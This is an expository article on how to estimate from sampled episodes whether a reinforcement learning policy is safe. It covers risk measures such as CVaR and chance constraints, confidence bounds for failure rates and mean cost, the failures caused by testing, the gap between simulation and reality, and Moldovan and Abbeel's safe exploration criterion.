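# Estimating from samples whether a policy is safe during reinforcement learning

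## Choosing the quantity that stands for safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Robots have learned to walk this way, and drones have learned to race. Trial and error is a poor way to learn when errors cause damage, and the field of safe reinforcement learning addresses this problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) includes in the field problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety limits matters while the agent learns, after it is deployed, or both.

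Training changes an agent's policy repeatedly, and each new policy may do harm when it runs. A person or an algorithm has to decide from a limited number of runs whether that policy is safe enough, which requires choosing a quantity to estimate. Several are available, and because they measure different things, two of them can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

### A robot that may fall

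For a humanoid robot learning to walk, the state describes its situation at one moment: joint angles, speed, and the height and tilt of its trunk. An action is a command to the joints. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose actions, in practice usually a neural network that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions. An episode is one run of a policy from start to end. The record of its states, actions, rewards and costs is also called an episode, or a trajectory. A training run may produce thousands of policies. A candidate policy is one that the algorithm has proposed but not yet adopted.

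In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulated ten-second episodes with 50 commands a second. For walking, they counted the robot as safe while its base was at least 0.67 metres above the ground, it leaned no more than 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) sideways and 0.5 radians forward or backward, and its centre of pressure stayed inside the area spanned by its feet.

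The reward in such a task is for walking well. Cost is a separate number that records harm or a broken constraint; in the simplest version it is 1 for every time step outside the safe bounds and 0 for every step inside them. The sum over an episode of $H$ steps is the episode cost,

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_t .$$

Many algorithms discount this sum by multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, because that makes learning easier. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, a step on the ground at time 400 has less than 2% of the weight of one at the start. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) drop the discount in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* when they limit the probability of a failure, arguing that in engineering a later threat is often as important as a present one. The sums below are undiscounted.

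The cost can instead be subtracted from the reward, but then someone has to choose its weight. In a squatting task, Mestres and colleagues found that an ordinary algorithm with a safety penalty in its reward did about as well as their constrained method, provided that the penalty had the right weight. The right weight varied a great deal from task to task, and they knew of no way to choose it beforehand. A limit on cost is easier to state and defend than a decision about how many metres walked are worth one fall.

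The constrained Markov decision process puts that limit into the problem itself. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds the cost and a cost limit $d$, and asks for the policy $\pi$ with the most reward among those that respect the limit:

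$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d ,$$

where $R$ is the total reward of an episode. The expectation in the constraint is a convention. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common forms of the constraint, some on the whole episode and some on each step, some on averages and some on probabilities.

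### The four quantities

**Expected episode cost**, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]$, is the average cost over all the episodes the policy could produce. It is useful mainly because cost has the same structure as reward, so for any fixed weight the two can be combined into a single reward and the usual algorithms apply. Every episode, good or bad, also contributes to the estimate. If the cost is 1 for an episode that ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the failure rate $p$.

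**The probability of exceeding a limit** leads to what engineers call a chance constraint:

$$\Pr{}_{\pi}(C > d) \le 1-\alpha .$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, at most one episode in twenty may cost more than $d$. The same condition has a second form. The value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest cost that an episode stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : \Pr(C \le z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

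$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ if and only if the probability that $C \le d$ is at least $\alpha$, so a limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint. Chow and colleagues recommend this constraint where there is a clear failure state, such as a collision.

**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average cost of the worst $1-\alpha$ share of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

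The second expression looks odd but is the useful one, since it turns a tail average into an ordinary expectation that an algorithm can estimate from episodes. CVaR suits cases in which the size of a bad outcome matters as well as its frequency. (Several papers index VaR and CVaR by the share in the tail, so that their level 0.1 is level 0.9 here.)

**The probability of being able to return** does not use the episode cost at all. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start from the observation that most theory of exploration assumes an ergodic environment, one in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A helicopter that has crashed cannot fly back to where it started, so for most physical machines the assumption is false. Their criterion asks what would happen if someone recalled the agent at a time $T$. The policy $\pi_o$ is safe if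 there is some return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\Pr\big(\text{reach home state } s_0 \text{ under } \pi_r \,\big|\, \pi_o \text{ ran from } s_0 \text{ until } T\big)\Big] \ \ge\ \text{safety level}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the belief, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics of the environment. The average over $\beta$ is needed because the agent must commit to one way home before it knows the true dynamics. Safety here is a property of policies, not states. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small example in which the same action in the same state is part of one policy that is safe at level 0.8 and another that is certain to end in a trap.

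### Two gaits with the same average

Suppose training produces two policies for the walking robot, each with episodes of 500 steps. The stumbling policy dips below the height limit for 20 steps in half of its episodes and then recovers. The falling policy walks perfectly in 39 out of 40 episodes. In the other one, it falls after two seconds and lies on the floor for the remaining 400 steps. Both policies have an expected cost of 10, since $0.5 \times 20 = 10$ for the stumbling policy and $0.025 \times 400 = 10$ for the falling policy.

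| Quantity | Stumbling policy | Falling policy | Safer by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected episode cost | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Probability of a cost above 25 | 0 | 0.025 | Stumbling |
| Probability of a cost above 10 | 0.5 | 0.025 | Falling |
| VaR at level 0.95 | 20 | 0 | Falling |
| VaR at level 0.99 | 20 | 400 | Stumbling |
| CVaR at level 0.95 | 20 | 200 | Stumbling |
| CVaR at level 0.99 | 20 | 400 | Stumbling |
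| Probability of return at the episode's end, if a fallen robot cannot get up | 1 | 0.975 | Stumbling |

With a cost limit of 25, both policies satisfy a constraint on expected cost. They also both satisfy a chance constraint at level 0.95, which allows 5% of episodes to exceed the limit, because the falling policy falls in only 2.5% of episodes. At level 0.99, the falling policy violates the constraint. Whether a policy satisfies a chance constraint therefore depends on the chosen limit and level, and a modest change in either can reverse the ranking. García and Fernández make a similar criticism of constrained criteria in general: a badly chosen threshold is too permissive or too restrictive.

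VaR does not depend on how severe the damage is beyond the threshold. The falling policy has a VaR of 0 at level 0.95 whether the robot scratches its casing or destroys itself. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an extreme example with two options. The first has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. VaR at level 0.7 is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses the second despite its one-in-five chance of a ten-billion cost, whereas a robot that minimises CVaR chooses the first.

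Majumdar and Pavone also object that the VaR of several robots running together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. This violates one of the six properties they propose for a sensible measure of risk. The falling policy is an example. One robot has a VaR of 0 at level 0.95, so the separate VaRs of three robots sum to 0. But if the robots are independent, the chance that at least one falls is 7.3%, so the VaR of their total cost is 400. Expected cost, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six properties. Majumdar and Pavone admit that the property VaR violates is hard to interpret in low-level control, where the parts of a cost cannot be run separately. For a single robot with one kind of failure, this violation is a weak reason to reject a chance constraint.

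CVaR separates the two gaits at every level above 0.5. Many texts define it as the expected cost given that the cost is at least VaR, which is correct only for continuous costs. At level 0.95 the falling policy has a VaR of 0, and every episode costs at least 0, so this definition gives the mean cost of 10 instead of the correct 200. The integral definition is safer for costs that count steps or collisions, because many episodes often have exactly the same cost.

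CVaR takes many episodes to estimate because only a small share of them affect it. It can also be inconsistent over time. Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan whose CVaR is acceptable from every state the robot could be in after one step, but unacceptable from the starting state.

The return criterion favours the stumbling policy only if we assume that a fallen robot can't get up; otherwise both policies score 1. The criterion's advantage is that it identifies the harm that ends the experiment, and nobody has to assign a numerical penalty to that harm first. But a robot that knocks over a bystander and then walks home still counts as safe under this criterion.

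None of the four quantities can correct for a bad cost function. If the cost is the number of steps a robot spends on the floor, one fall counts as much as twenty stumbles, which is far too low if the fall breaks a leg. Majumdar and Pavone ask for costs to be expressed in money, so that the risk of running a robot is the deposit an authority would demand before letting it operate.

### How far an average can mislead

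A guarantee on expected cost does not apply to any single episode. *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes constraints that respond to the tail, argues that a policy can meet an expected-cost limit by offsetting rare catastrophes with many safe runs, as the falling policy does.

A limit on the mean cost also limits the average cost of the worst episodes. Because costs are never negative, the worst $1-\alpha$ share of episodes cannot contribute more to the mean than all episodes together, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \mathbb{E}[C]/(1-\alpha)$. If the mean is at most 25, the worst tenth of episodes average at most 250.

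Trained policies do come close to that ceiling. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran final policies for 100 episodes each on simulated benchmark tasks with a cost limit of 25. On the navigation task PointPush1, policies from a standard algorithm had an average cost of 8 over all episodes and 76 over the worst tenth. Policies from the paper's own method averaged 20 and 204. Nearly all of the cost came from a tenth of the episodes. On a second navigation task, policies trained with constrained policy optimisation, a widely used method, averaged 19 overall and 139 over the worst tenth. These figures are rough because each tail estimate rests on ten episodes and most results come from three training runs. The policies that met the mean limit on these tasks also performed them badly, and those that earned high reward on the second task exceeded the mean limit.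 The study therefore shows that a policy can meet a mean limit and still have a bad tail, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen with a *useful* navigation policy.

A stricter safety measure can also reduce reward. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on the second task in four different ways, reward collapsed before the tail came under the limit. In simulated locomotion, however, their method kept the worst-tenth average below 25 in every training run on three of four tasks and still earned high reward. Depending on the task, a tail limit may leave an algorithm with no policy worth running. The strictest measure requires every episode to respect the limit with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues note that such constraints usually lower the reward, and Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car whose goal is never to crash would stay in its garage.

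There is a way to get a probability guarantee out of an expected cost, at a price. The probability that an episode contains at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$\Pr(\text{some } s_t \text{ unsafe}) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\textstyle\sum_t \mathbf{1}(s_t \text{ unsafe})\Big].$$

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps per episode below 0.05 is enough to keep the probability of any unsafe step in an episode below 5%. Mestres and colleagues use a cost based on this inequality because the direct version, a single pass or fail per episode, tended to stall learning. The substitute is safe but can be very conservative, since a policy can meet the 5% limit and still far exceed the 0.05 limit. The falling policy has an unsafe step in only 2.5% of episodes, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 10, which is 200 times the limit, because a robot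 on the floor counts again at every step.

### Chance and ignorance

All of these quantities contain chance, and the person who estimates them is also ignorant of the environment. The two are easy to confuse because both appear as probabilities. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate them in one line:

$$x_{t+1} = f^*(x_t, a_t) + w_t .$$

The next state is a function $f^*$ of the current state and action, plus random noise $w_t$ from things like a gust of wind or a slippery patch. Knowing $f^*$ perfectly would not remove this noise. The function is unknown at first, and each episode narrows down what it could be. García and Fernández call the uncertainty due to noise "inherent uncertainty" and the uncertainty about $f^*$ "parameter uncertainty". Other work usually calls them aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

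More data reduces uncertainty about a policy's failure rate, but not the failure rate itself. If a robot falls in one of every forty episodes on average, there is a 60% chance that its operators will see no falls in the first twenty, and they may well believe the policy is perfect. After ten thousand episodes they will know the failure rate very precisely, but the robot will keep falling just as often unless they change the policy or the robot. A proper safety statement therefore includes two probabilities, for example that the failure rate $p$ is at most 0.01, with an error probability $\delta$ of 0.05. Here $p$ describes what the robot does, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the estimate is wrong.

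Some methods combine noise and uncertainty about the environment into one number. Moldovan and Abbeel's return probability averages over both, so a value of 0.9 may mean that one attempt to return in ten fails by chance, or that returning always succeeds in nine of ten equally plausible environments and never in the tenth. Further exploration would resolve the second case but not change the first. Stachowicz and Levine, as described in *BCPPO* (2026), apply CVaR to the pooled predictions of several learned models, so the resulting tail also reflects both the spread of outcomes and the disagreement among the models.

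### The last policy or every policy

An engineer may want only the final policy to be safe, or every policy that runs during training. Vignola and colleagues write the stronger requirement as $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}[C] \le d$ for every episode $n$, under the true dynamics, where $\pi_n$ is the policy that runs in that episode. They point out that many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes are safe only after they have converged. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists whether each method comes with a proof of safety during training, a proof of safety after convergence, or neither. Several of the most popular methods, including constrained policy optimisation, have neither.

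Which requirement applies depends on where the training happens. Mestres and colleagues trained their humanoid in simulation and then moved the finished policy to the real machine, so falls during training did no damage. When an agent learns on the real machine, a fall can damage it. In *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, Niekum sets a challenge for this kind of learning, which is to take a walking robot from a hand-coded gait of 19.5 centimetres a second to the best known gait, 28 centimetres a second, without more falls while it learns.

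The stronger requirement depends on some prior knowledge of the dynamics, because without it no policy can count as safe before it has run. Vignola and colleagues therefore assume that at least one policy is safe under every model they consider plausible at the outset. García and Fernández describe the alternative, in which an agent explores at random and has to enter a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

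Even the stronger requirement permits repeated falls, because it limits only the expected cost of each policy. If every policy in a training run behaved like the falling policy, each would have an expected cost of 10, below the limit of 25, so all of them would meet the requirement. The robot would still fall about 25 times over a thousand training episodes.

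## Setting the number of episodes for a given confidence

The number of episodes needed to support a claim such as "the failure rate is at most 1%, with an error probability of 5%" is easiest to work out for one fixed policy that runs $n$ times, where each episode starts afresh and does not affect the others. The tester must fix the policy before the test begins and use new episodes, because a policy has already adapted to the episodes it trained on. How the policy was produced doesn't matter. The certificates for groups of agents in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise hold however the agents learned, as long as the validation runs are fresh and independent.

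### Episodes without a failure

Suppose the walking robot completes $n$ test episodes and never falls. If its failure rate is $p$, it gets through one episode with probability $1-p$ and through all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. A robot with a higher failure rate is even less likely to manage it. The tester therefore picks $n$ large enough that a policy with failure rate $p$ or worse would rarely pass:

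$$(1-p)^n \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)} \ \approx\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 299 episodes. The table shows the number of episodes for other failure rates and confidence levels, where confidence is $1-\delta$.

| Failure rate to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
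| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

The number of episodes needed depends much less on the confidence than on the failure rate to be ruled out. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes the error probability fifty times smaller and takes 2.3 times as many episodes, while ruling out a failure rate fifty times smaller takes fifty times as many. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a target of one failure in a billion runs for software, for which the rule requires three billion runs without a failure. Targets that low require methods that use more than a count of failures.

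At 95% confidence $\ln(1/\delta)$ is almost exactly 3, so $n$ episodes without a failure put the failure rate below about $3/n$. Medicine has used this shortcut for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero, or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. Roboticists have reason to remember it too, since their trials are often few. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials has a 95% lower bound of only 83.2% on its success rate. (That bound is two-sided, and so allows for errors in both directions. The one-sided rule above gives 86.1%.)

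The 95% confidence means that at most one in twenty policies with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass the test. It is not the probability that a policy that passes is safe, which depends on how many of the candidates were unsafe.

### When some episodes fail

The usual tool for a test with failures in it is the Clopper-Pearson bound. After $k$ failures in $n$ episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value $p_U$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have had a probability of exactly $\delta$:

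$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} \;=\; \delta .$$

When $k = 0$, the sum has one term and the equation becomes the zero-failure rule. In general, the solution is the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$, which statistical software can compute. The bound is exact in the sense that its error probability never exceeds $\delta$ for any sample size or true failure rate.

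The normal approximation from introductory statistics has no such guarantee, and it is least reliable when the sample contains no failures, the case most important to safety tests. It then gives an interval of zero width around a failure rate of zero. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) reject it for this reason. They propose an acceptance test for policies bought from a vendor, whose internals the customer cannot inspect, and calculate how many episodes are needed to certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. With no failures, 45 episodes are enough. One failure raises the requirement to 77 episodes, ten failures to 306, and a hundred failures to 2,275. Longer tests allow a higher observed failure rate, 4.4% over 2,275 episodes compared with 1.3% over 77.

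GS and colleagues suggest starting with few episodes and adding more only while a pass still looks feasible. This is a sensible way to save episodes, but the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the tester set $n$ in advance. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 5% has a 9.9% chance of getting through 45 episodes without a failure. If the tester responds to a single failure by extending the test to 77 episodes, and the policy passes if the extra 32 episodes have no failures, its chance of passing rises by 4.6 percentage points to 14.5%. The tester meant to allow only 10%. Anyone who checks the results along the way, or runs many tests in one training run, needs a bound designed for repeated looks.

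### Average cost

For the expected episode cost, the first step is to divide the cost by its largest possible value, so that it lies between 0 and 1. For the walking robot with 500 steps per episode, the divisor is 500. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the probability that the true mean exceeds the sample mean by a margin $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - \bar C \ge \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

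episodes are enough. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.1 takes 150 episodes and a margin of 0.01 takes about 15,000. In the robot's own units these margins are 50 steps and 5 steps on the floor. Confidence again costs only a logarithm, but precision is even dearer than before, because halving the margin quadruples the number of episodes.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the costs except their range, so the margin does not depend on the observed values. This can make the bound too loose to be useful. On a simulated navigation task, GS and colleagues ran one policy for 10,000 episodes and observed a mean cost of 29.28 and a mean reward of 21.72. Hoeffding's upper bound on the cost was 44.28, which is loose but usable, but the lower bound on the reward was −278.27. The margins correspond to a range of 1,000 for the cost and 20,000 for the reward, and the second range is so wide that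 the margin is many times larger than the mean reward.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derive a bound that tightens when the costs vary little. They start from an older result, Bennett's inequality, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \bar C + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

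The difficulty is that $V$, the true variance of the cost, is unknown. Maurer and Pontil therefore prove a second inequality, which bounds the true standard deviation by the sample standard deviation plus $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(n-1)}$. They substitute it into the first and give each step half of the error probability, which turns $\ln(1/\delta)$ into $\ln(2/\delta)$. The result is the empirical Bernstein bound,

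$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \bar C + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance. The middle term shrinks with $\sqrt n$, as Hoeffding's margin does, but a small variance makes it small from the start. The last term shrinks with $n$ itself. If every episode has the same cost, only the last term remains, and a margin of 0.01 takes 862 episodes instead of 15,000.

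The two gaits from the previous section, one with frequent short stumbles and one with a long fall once every forty episodes, show a less extreme gain. Both have a mean cost of 10 against a limit of 25, so the margin must be at most 15 steps, or 0.03 on the scaled cost. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,665 episodes for either gait. If the sample variance is close to the true variance, the empirical Bernstein bound requires about 320 episodes for the stumbling gait and 550 for the falling gait, whose costs vary more.

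*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, says that using an estimated variance loosens the bound relatively little overall, but the effect is still noticeable in short tests. If an episode's cost is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, 299 episodes without a failure give an upper bound on the failure probability of 1.0% by Clopper-Pearson, 2.9% by empirical Bernstein and 7.1% by Hoeffding. There is no reason to use anything but Clopper-Pearson for pass-or-fail outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality gives a slightly tighter bound than empirical Bernstein when the variance is near its maximum of 1/4, which happens when about half of the episodes have the highest possible cost and the rest have none.

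### The distance to the limit

In practice the tester isn't free to choose $\varepsilon$. The margin has to fit between the policy's true cost and the cost limit, so the distance between them determines the number of episodes. With the limit at 25 steps out of 500, Hoeffding's inequality gives these numbers at 95% confidence:

| True mean cost | Distance to the limit | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1,665 |
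| 20 | 5 | about 15,000 |
| 24 | 1 | about 374,000 |
| 25 | 0 | No number is enough |

The policy in the last row satisfies the constraint exactly, and no finite test can confirm that it does. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* treats a test as inconclusive when the limit falls inside the confidence interval, rather than as evidence that the policy breaks the limit. This matters for constrained reinforcement learning because an algorithm that maximizes reward under a cost limit often produces a policy that uses the whole allowance.

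GS and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated car. They counted an episode as a failure if the car missed its goal or exceeded its cost limit, and they accepted a policy if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. The best of four policies failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes, but its upper bound was 5.1%, so they rejected it. They would have accepted it if they had observed the same failure rate over 15,000 to 16,000 episodes.

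The squared distance also appears inside learning algorithms. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) study an agent that knows one safe action for each state and explores others from it. If the agent doesn't know how far the cost of the safe action is below the limit, it has to repeat the action to find out. The number of repetitions is between 16 and 64 times $\log K$ divided by the square of that distance, where $K$ is the number of training episodes. Exploration is therefore delayed for a long time when the cost is only just below the limit.

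The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, with miles in place of episodes. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, takes as its benchmark the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than this takes 275 million miles without a death, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover in 12.5 years. If there are deaths, the test needs more miles. For an 80% chance of showing that the cars are safer than human drivers, a test needs 11 billion miles if they are actually 20% safer, and 215 billion if they are 5% safer.

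### Safe policies that fail the test

The error probability $\delta$ limits only the probability of accepting an unsafe policy. The probability of rejecting a safe one can be much higher. For example, a policy with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, gets through 299 episodes without a failure only 22% of the time, since $0.995^{299} \approx 0.22$. To pass with a probability of 95%, a policy needs a failure rate of about 0.017%, nearly sixty times lower than the limit.

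A longer test that tolerates some failures is less likely to reject a safe policy and is equally strict with unsafe ones. All three tests below reject a policy with a failure rate of 1% or more at least 95% of the time.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 299 episodes, no failures allowed | Chance of passing 1,049 episodes, 5 failures allowed | Chance of passing 1,940 episodes, 12 failures allowed |
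|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 57% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The right test depends on how safe the tester expects the policy to be. The shortest test is a reasonable risk for a policy that almost never fails, but if the policy fails at half the permitted rate, the tester needs more than six times as many episodes to have a good chance of recognising it as safe.

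Kalra and Paddock show how easy this is to miss in a calculation. With 5 billion miles, a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers has only an even chance of passing, because the calculation that gives 5 billion controls only the risk of accepting an unsafe fleet. Driving the 11 billion miles quoted above raises the chance to 80%. They also point out that if a safer car is rejected, people go on dying in crashes that it would have avoided. The harm is usually milder in reinforcement learning, where the agent keeps its old policy and learns more slowly, although an algorithm that rejects most of its good candidates may hardly improve at all.

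Comparing two policies with each other takes more episodes than comparing one with a fixed limit, because both failure rates are uncertain. *Physical AI* reports that telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials of each policy, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Failures caused by the test

Testing a policy on a real machine does damage. Certifying a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ episodes, and a policy with that failure rate fails three times on average in that many episodes. This average doesn't depend on $p$. It is three failures in 299 episodes for a limit of 1%, and three in 3 million for a limit of one in a million. At 99% confidence, the average is 4.6 failures.

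A tester who allows no failures can stop at the first one, so an unsafe candidate causes at most one accident. But if training produces hundreds of candidates that are rejected this way, testing them causes hundreds of accidents. Tests that are less likely to reject safe policies also cause more harm. A policy with a failure rate of 0.5% will usually pass the 1,940-episode test, but it will fail about ten times during the test. Certifying the mean cost of the falling policy takes about 42 falls with Hoeffding's inequality and about 14 with the empirical Bernstein bound.

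Whether a full-length certification test is worthwhile depends on how long the policy will run afterwards. Suppose the algorithm replaces each policy after 100 episodes. A policy with a 1% failure rate then causes, on average, one failure in use and three during the test. Testing every policy would do more harm than it prevents, unless the rejected policies are much worse. For a final policy that will run for a million episodes, three failures during testing are few compared with the number the test could prevent.

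Likewise, a fleet of self-driving cars that is 20% safer than human drivers would kill about 99 people over the 11 billion miles of its test, while human drivers would kill about 124 over the same distance. The test saves lives while it runs if the cars carry passengers who would have travelled anyway, but it adds about 99 deaths if the cars are on the road only for the test.

### Simulated and real episodes

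In a simulator, falls do no damage and episodes run quickly. GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each combination of policy and test condition. A real humanoid could finish 299 ten-second episodes in 50 minutes, not counting the time to pick it up and put it back. Three million would take 347 days without a pause. Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)*, see needing fewer real episodes as a main advantage of learning from a model, since it means fewer real failures. They also note that if the model is wrong in some states, the agent can learn behaviour that is safe in simulation and dangerous outside it.

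All the bounds in this section apply to the environment that produced the episodes, and a small change in that environment can alter the failure rate by far more than the sampling error. On the navigation task, the best policy of GS and colleagues failed in 2.9% of 10,000 simulated episodes, with an upper bound of 3.3%. When they added random noise to the policy's observations, scaled to 5% of each measurement's range, the failure rate rose to 38.9%. The same amount of noise in the policy's actions made almost no difference. Running more episodes in the noiseless simulator would not have revealed the effect of observation noise. A safety guarantee obtained in simulation applies to the real machine only if there is some limit on how much the simulator and the machine can differ, and Vignola and colleagues have to assume such a limit to prove that their method is safe.

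Real episodes have the right dynamics but are less likely to be independent than simulated ones. A simulator can draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode. *Physical AI* notes that trials on a robot may share a setup or an operator, or follow one another in continuous operation. Suppose a team runs 30 episodes a day for ten days without a fall, and whether the robot falls depends mostly on the condition of the floor that day. The 300 episodes would put the failure rate below 1% if they were independent. But the team has seen the floor on only ten days, so the floor could still make the robot fall on as many as 26% of days.

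## Estimating safety before acting with Moldovan and Abbeel's method

A policy that only just meets its failure limit fails about three times on average in a test long enough to certify that limit. A helicopter that breaks the first time it fails can't be tested this way, so Moldovan and Abbeel estimate safety before the agent acts, from a belief about how its environment works. Their algorithm computes a lower bound on the probability that the agent could still get home from wherever its exploration takes it, and allows only plans for which this bound is high enough.

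### Why exploration algorithms assume that mistakes can be undone

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to find out what its actions do, and many algorithms encourage this exploration with a bonus. R-max, a well-known example, adds the largest possible reward to every action whose effects the agent doesn't yet know well, then plans as though the bonus were real. The agent therefore seeks out those actions and either finds a high reward or learns that there is none. This general approach is called optimism in the face of uncertainty.

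Optimism works if the agent can recover when an action turns out worse than expected. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that optimism effectively assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that papers on exploration present ergodicity, the assumption that every mistake can eventually be corrected, as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting problems.

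The assumption is still common. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, relies on it to prove that an algorithm learns as fast as possible in the long run, and describes it as fairly standard. Like most recent theorists, Boone calls environments that satisfy it "communicating" and keeps "ergodic" for a stricter condition, under which the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, also give a textbook definition that applies to every fixed policy. Two rooms with an open door between them are ergodic in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense but not in the stricter senses, because an agent that stays put never sees the other room.

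Optimistic algorithms can fail even when nothing breaks. In the video game Breakout, a wall with a hole only in its middle is a valid image, but no sequence of moves produces it from a full wall. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, show that an optimistic algorithm assigns high rewards to such unreachable states and keeps trying to reach them, so it keeps losing reward at a constant rate. Their algorithm stops trying to reach states that look unreachable, but it still requires that the agent can return to its starting state from anywhere it can go, which is impossible after a crash.

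Without any such assumption, no algorithm can guarantee good results. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't know in advance which is which. Trying either action risks permanently low reward, but ignoring either risks missing the high reward. The agent therefore needs some other source of information. Plaut and colleagues add a mentor it can ask, and Moldovan and Abbeel add prior knowledge in the form of a belief.

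### A policy that can be recalled

Moldovan and Abbeel base their idea of safe learning on how a novice pilot learns to fly a model helicopter. The pilot lifts it barely off the ground, sets it down again, and for a long time keeps it low enough to land safely by switching off the motor. The pilot does dangerous things only when it is still possible to return to safety.

In the formula for the return criterion, the agent leaves its home state $s_0$ under an outbound policy $\pi_o$ and switches to a return policy $\pi_r$ at a recall time $T$. Moldovan and Abbeel make $T$ random. After each step, the recall comes with probability $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it comes after about 100 steps on average. In an ergodic environment that the agent knows, every policy meets the criterion at every safety level. The constraint therefore has no effect in the environments where ordinary exploration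 algorithms have guarantees.

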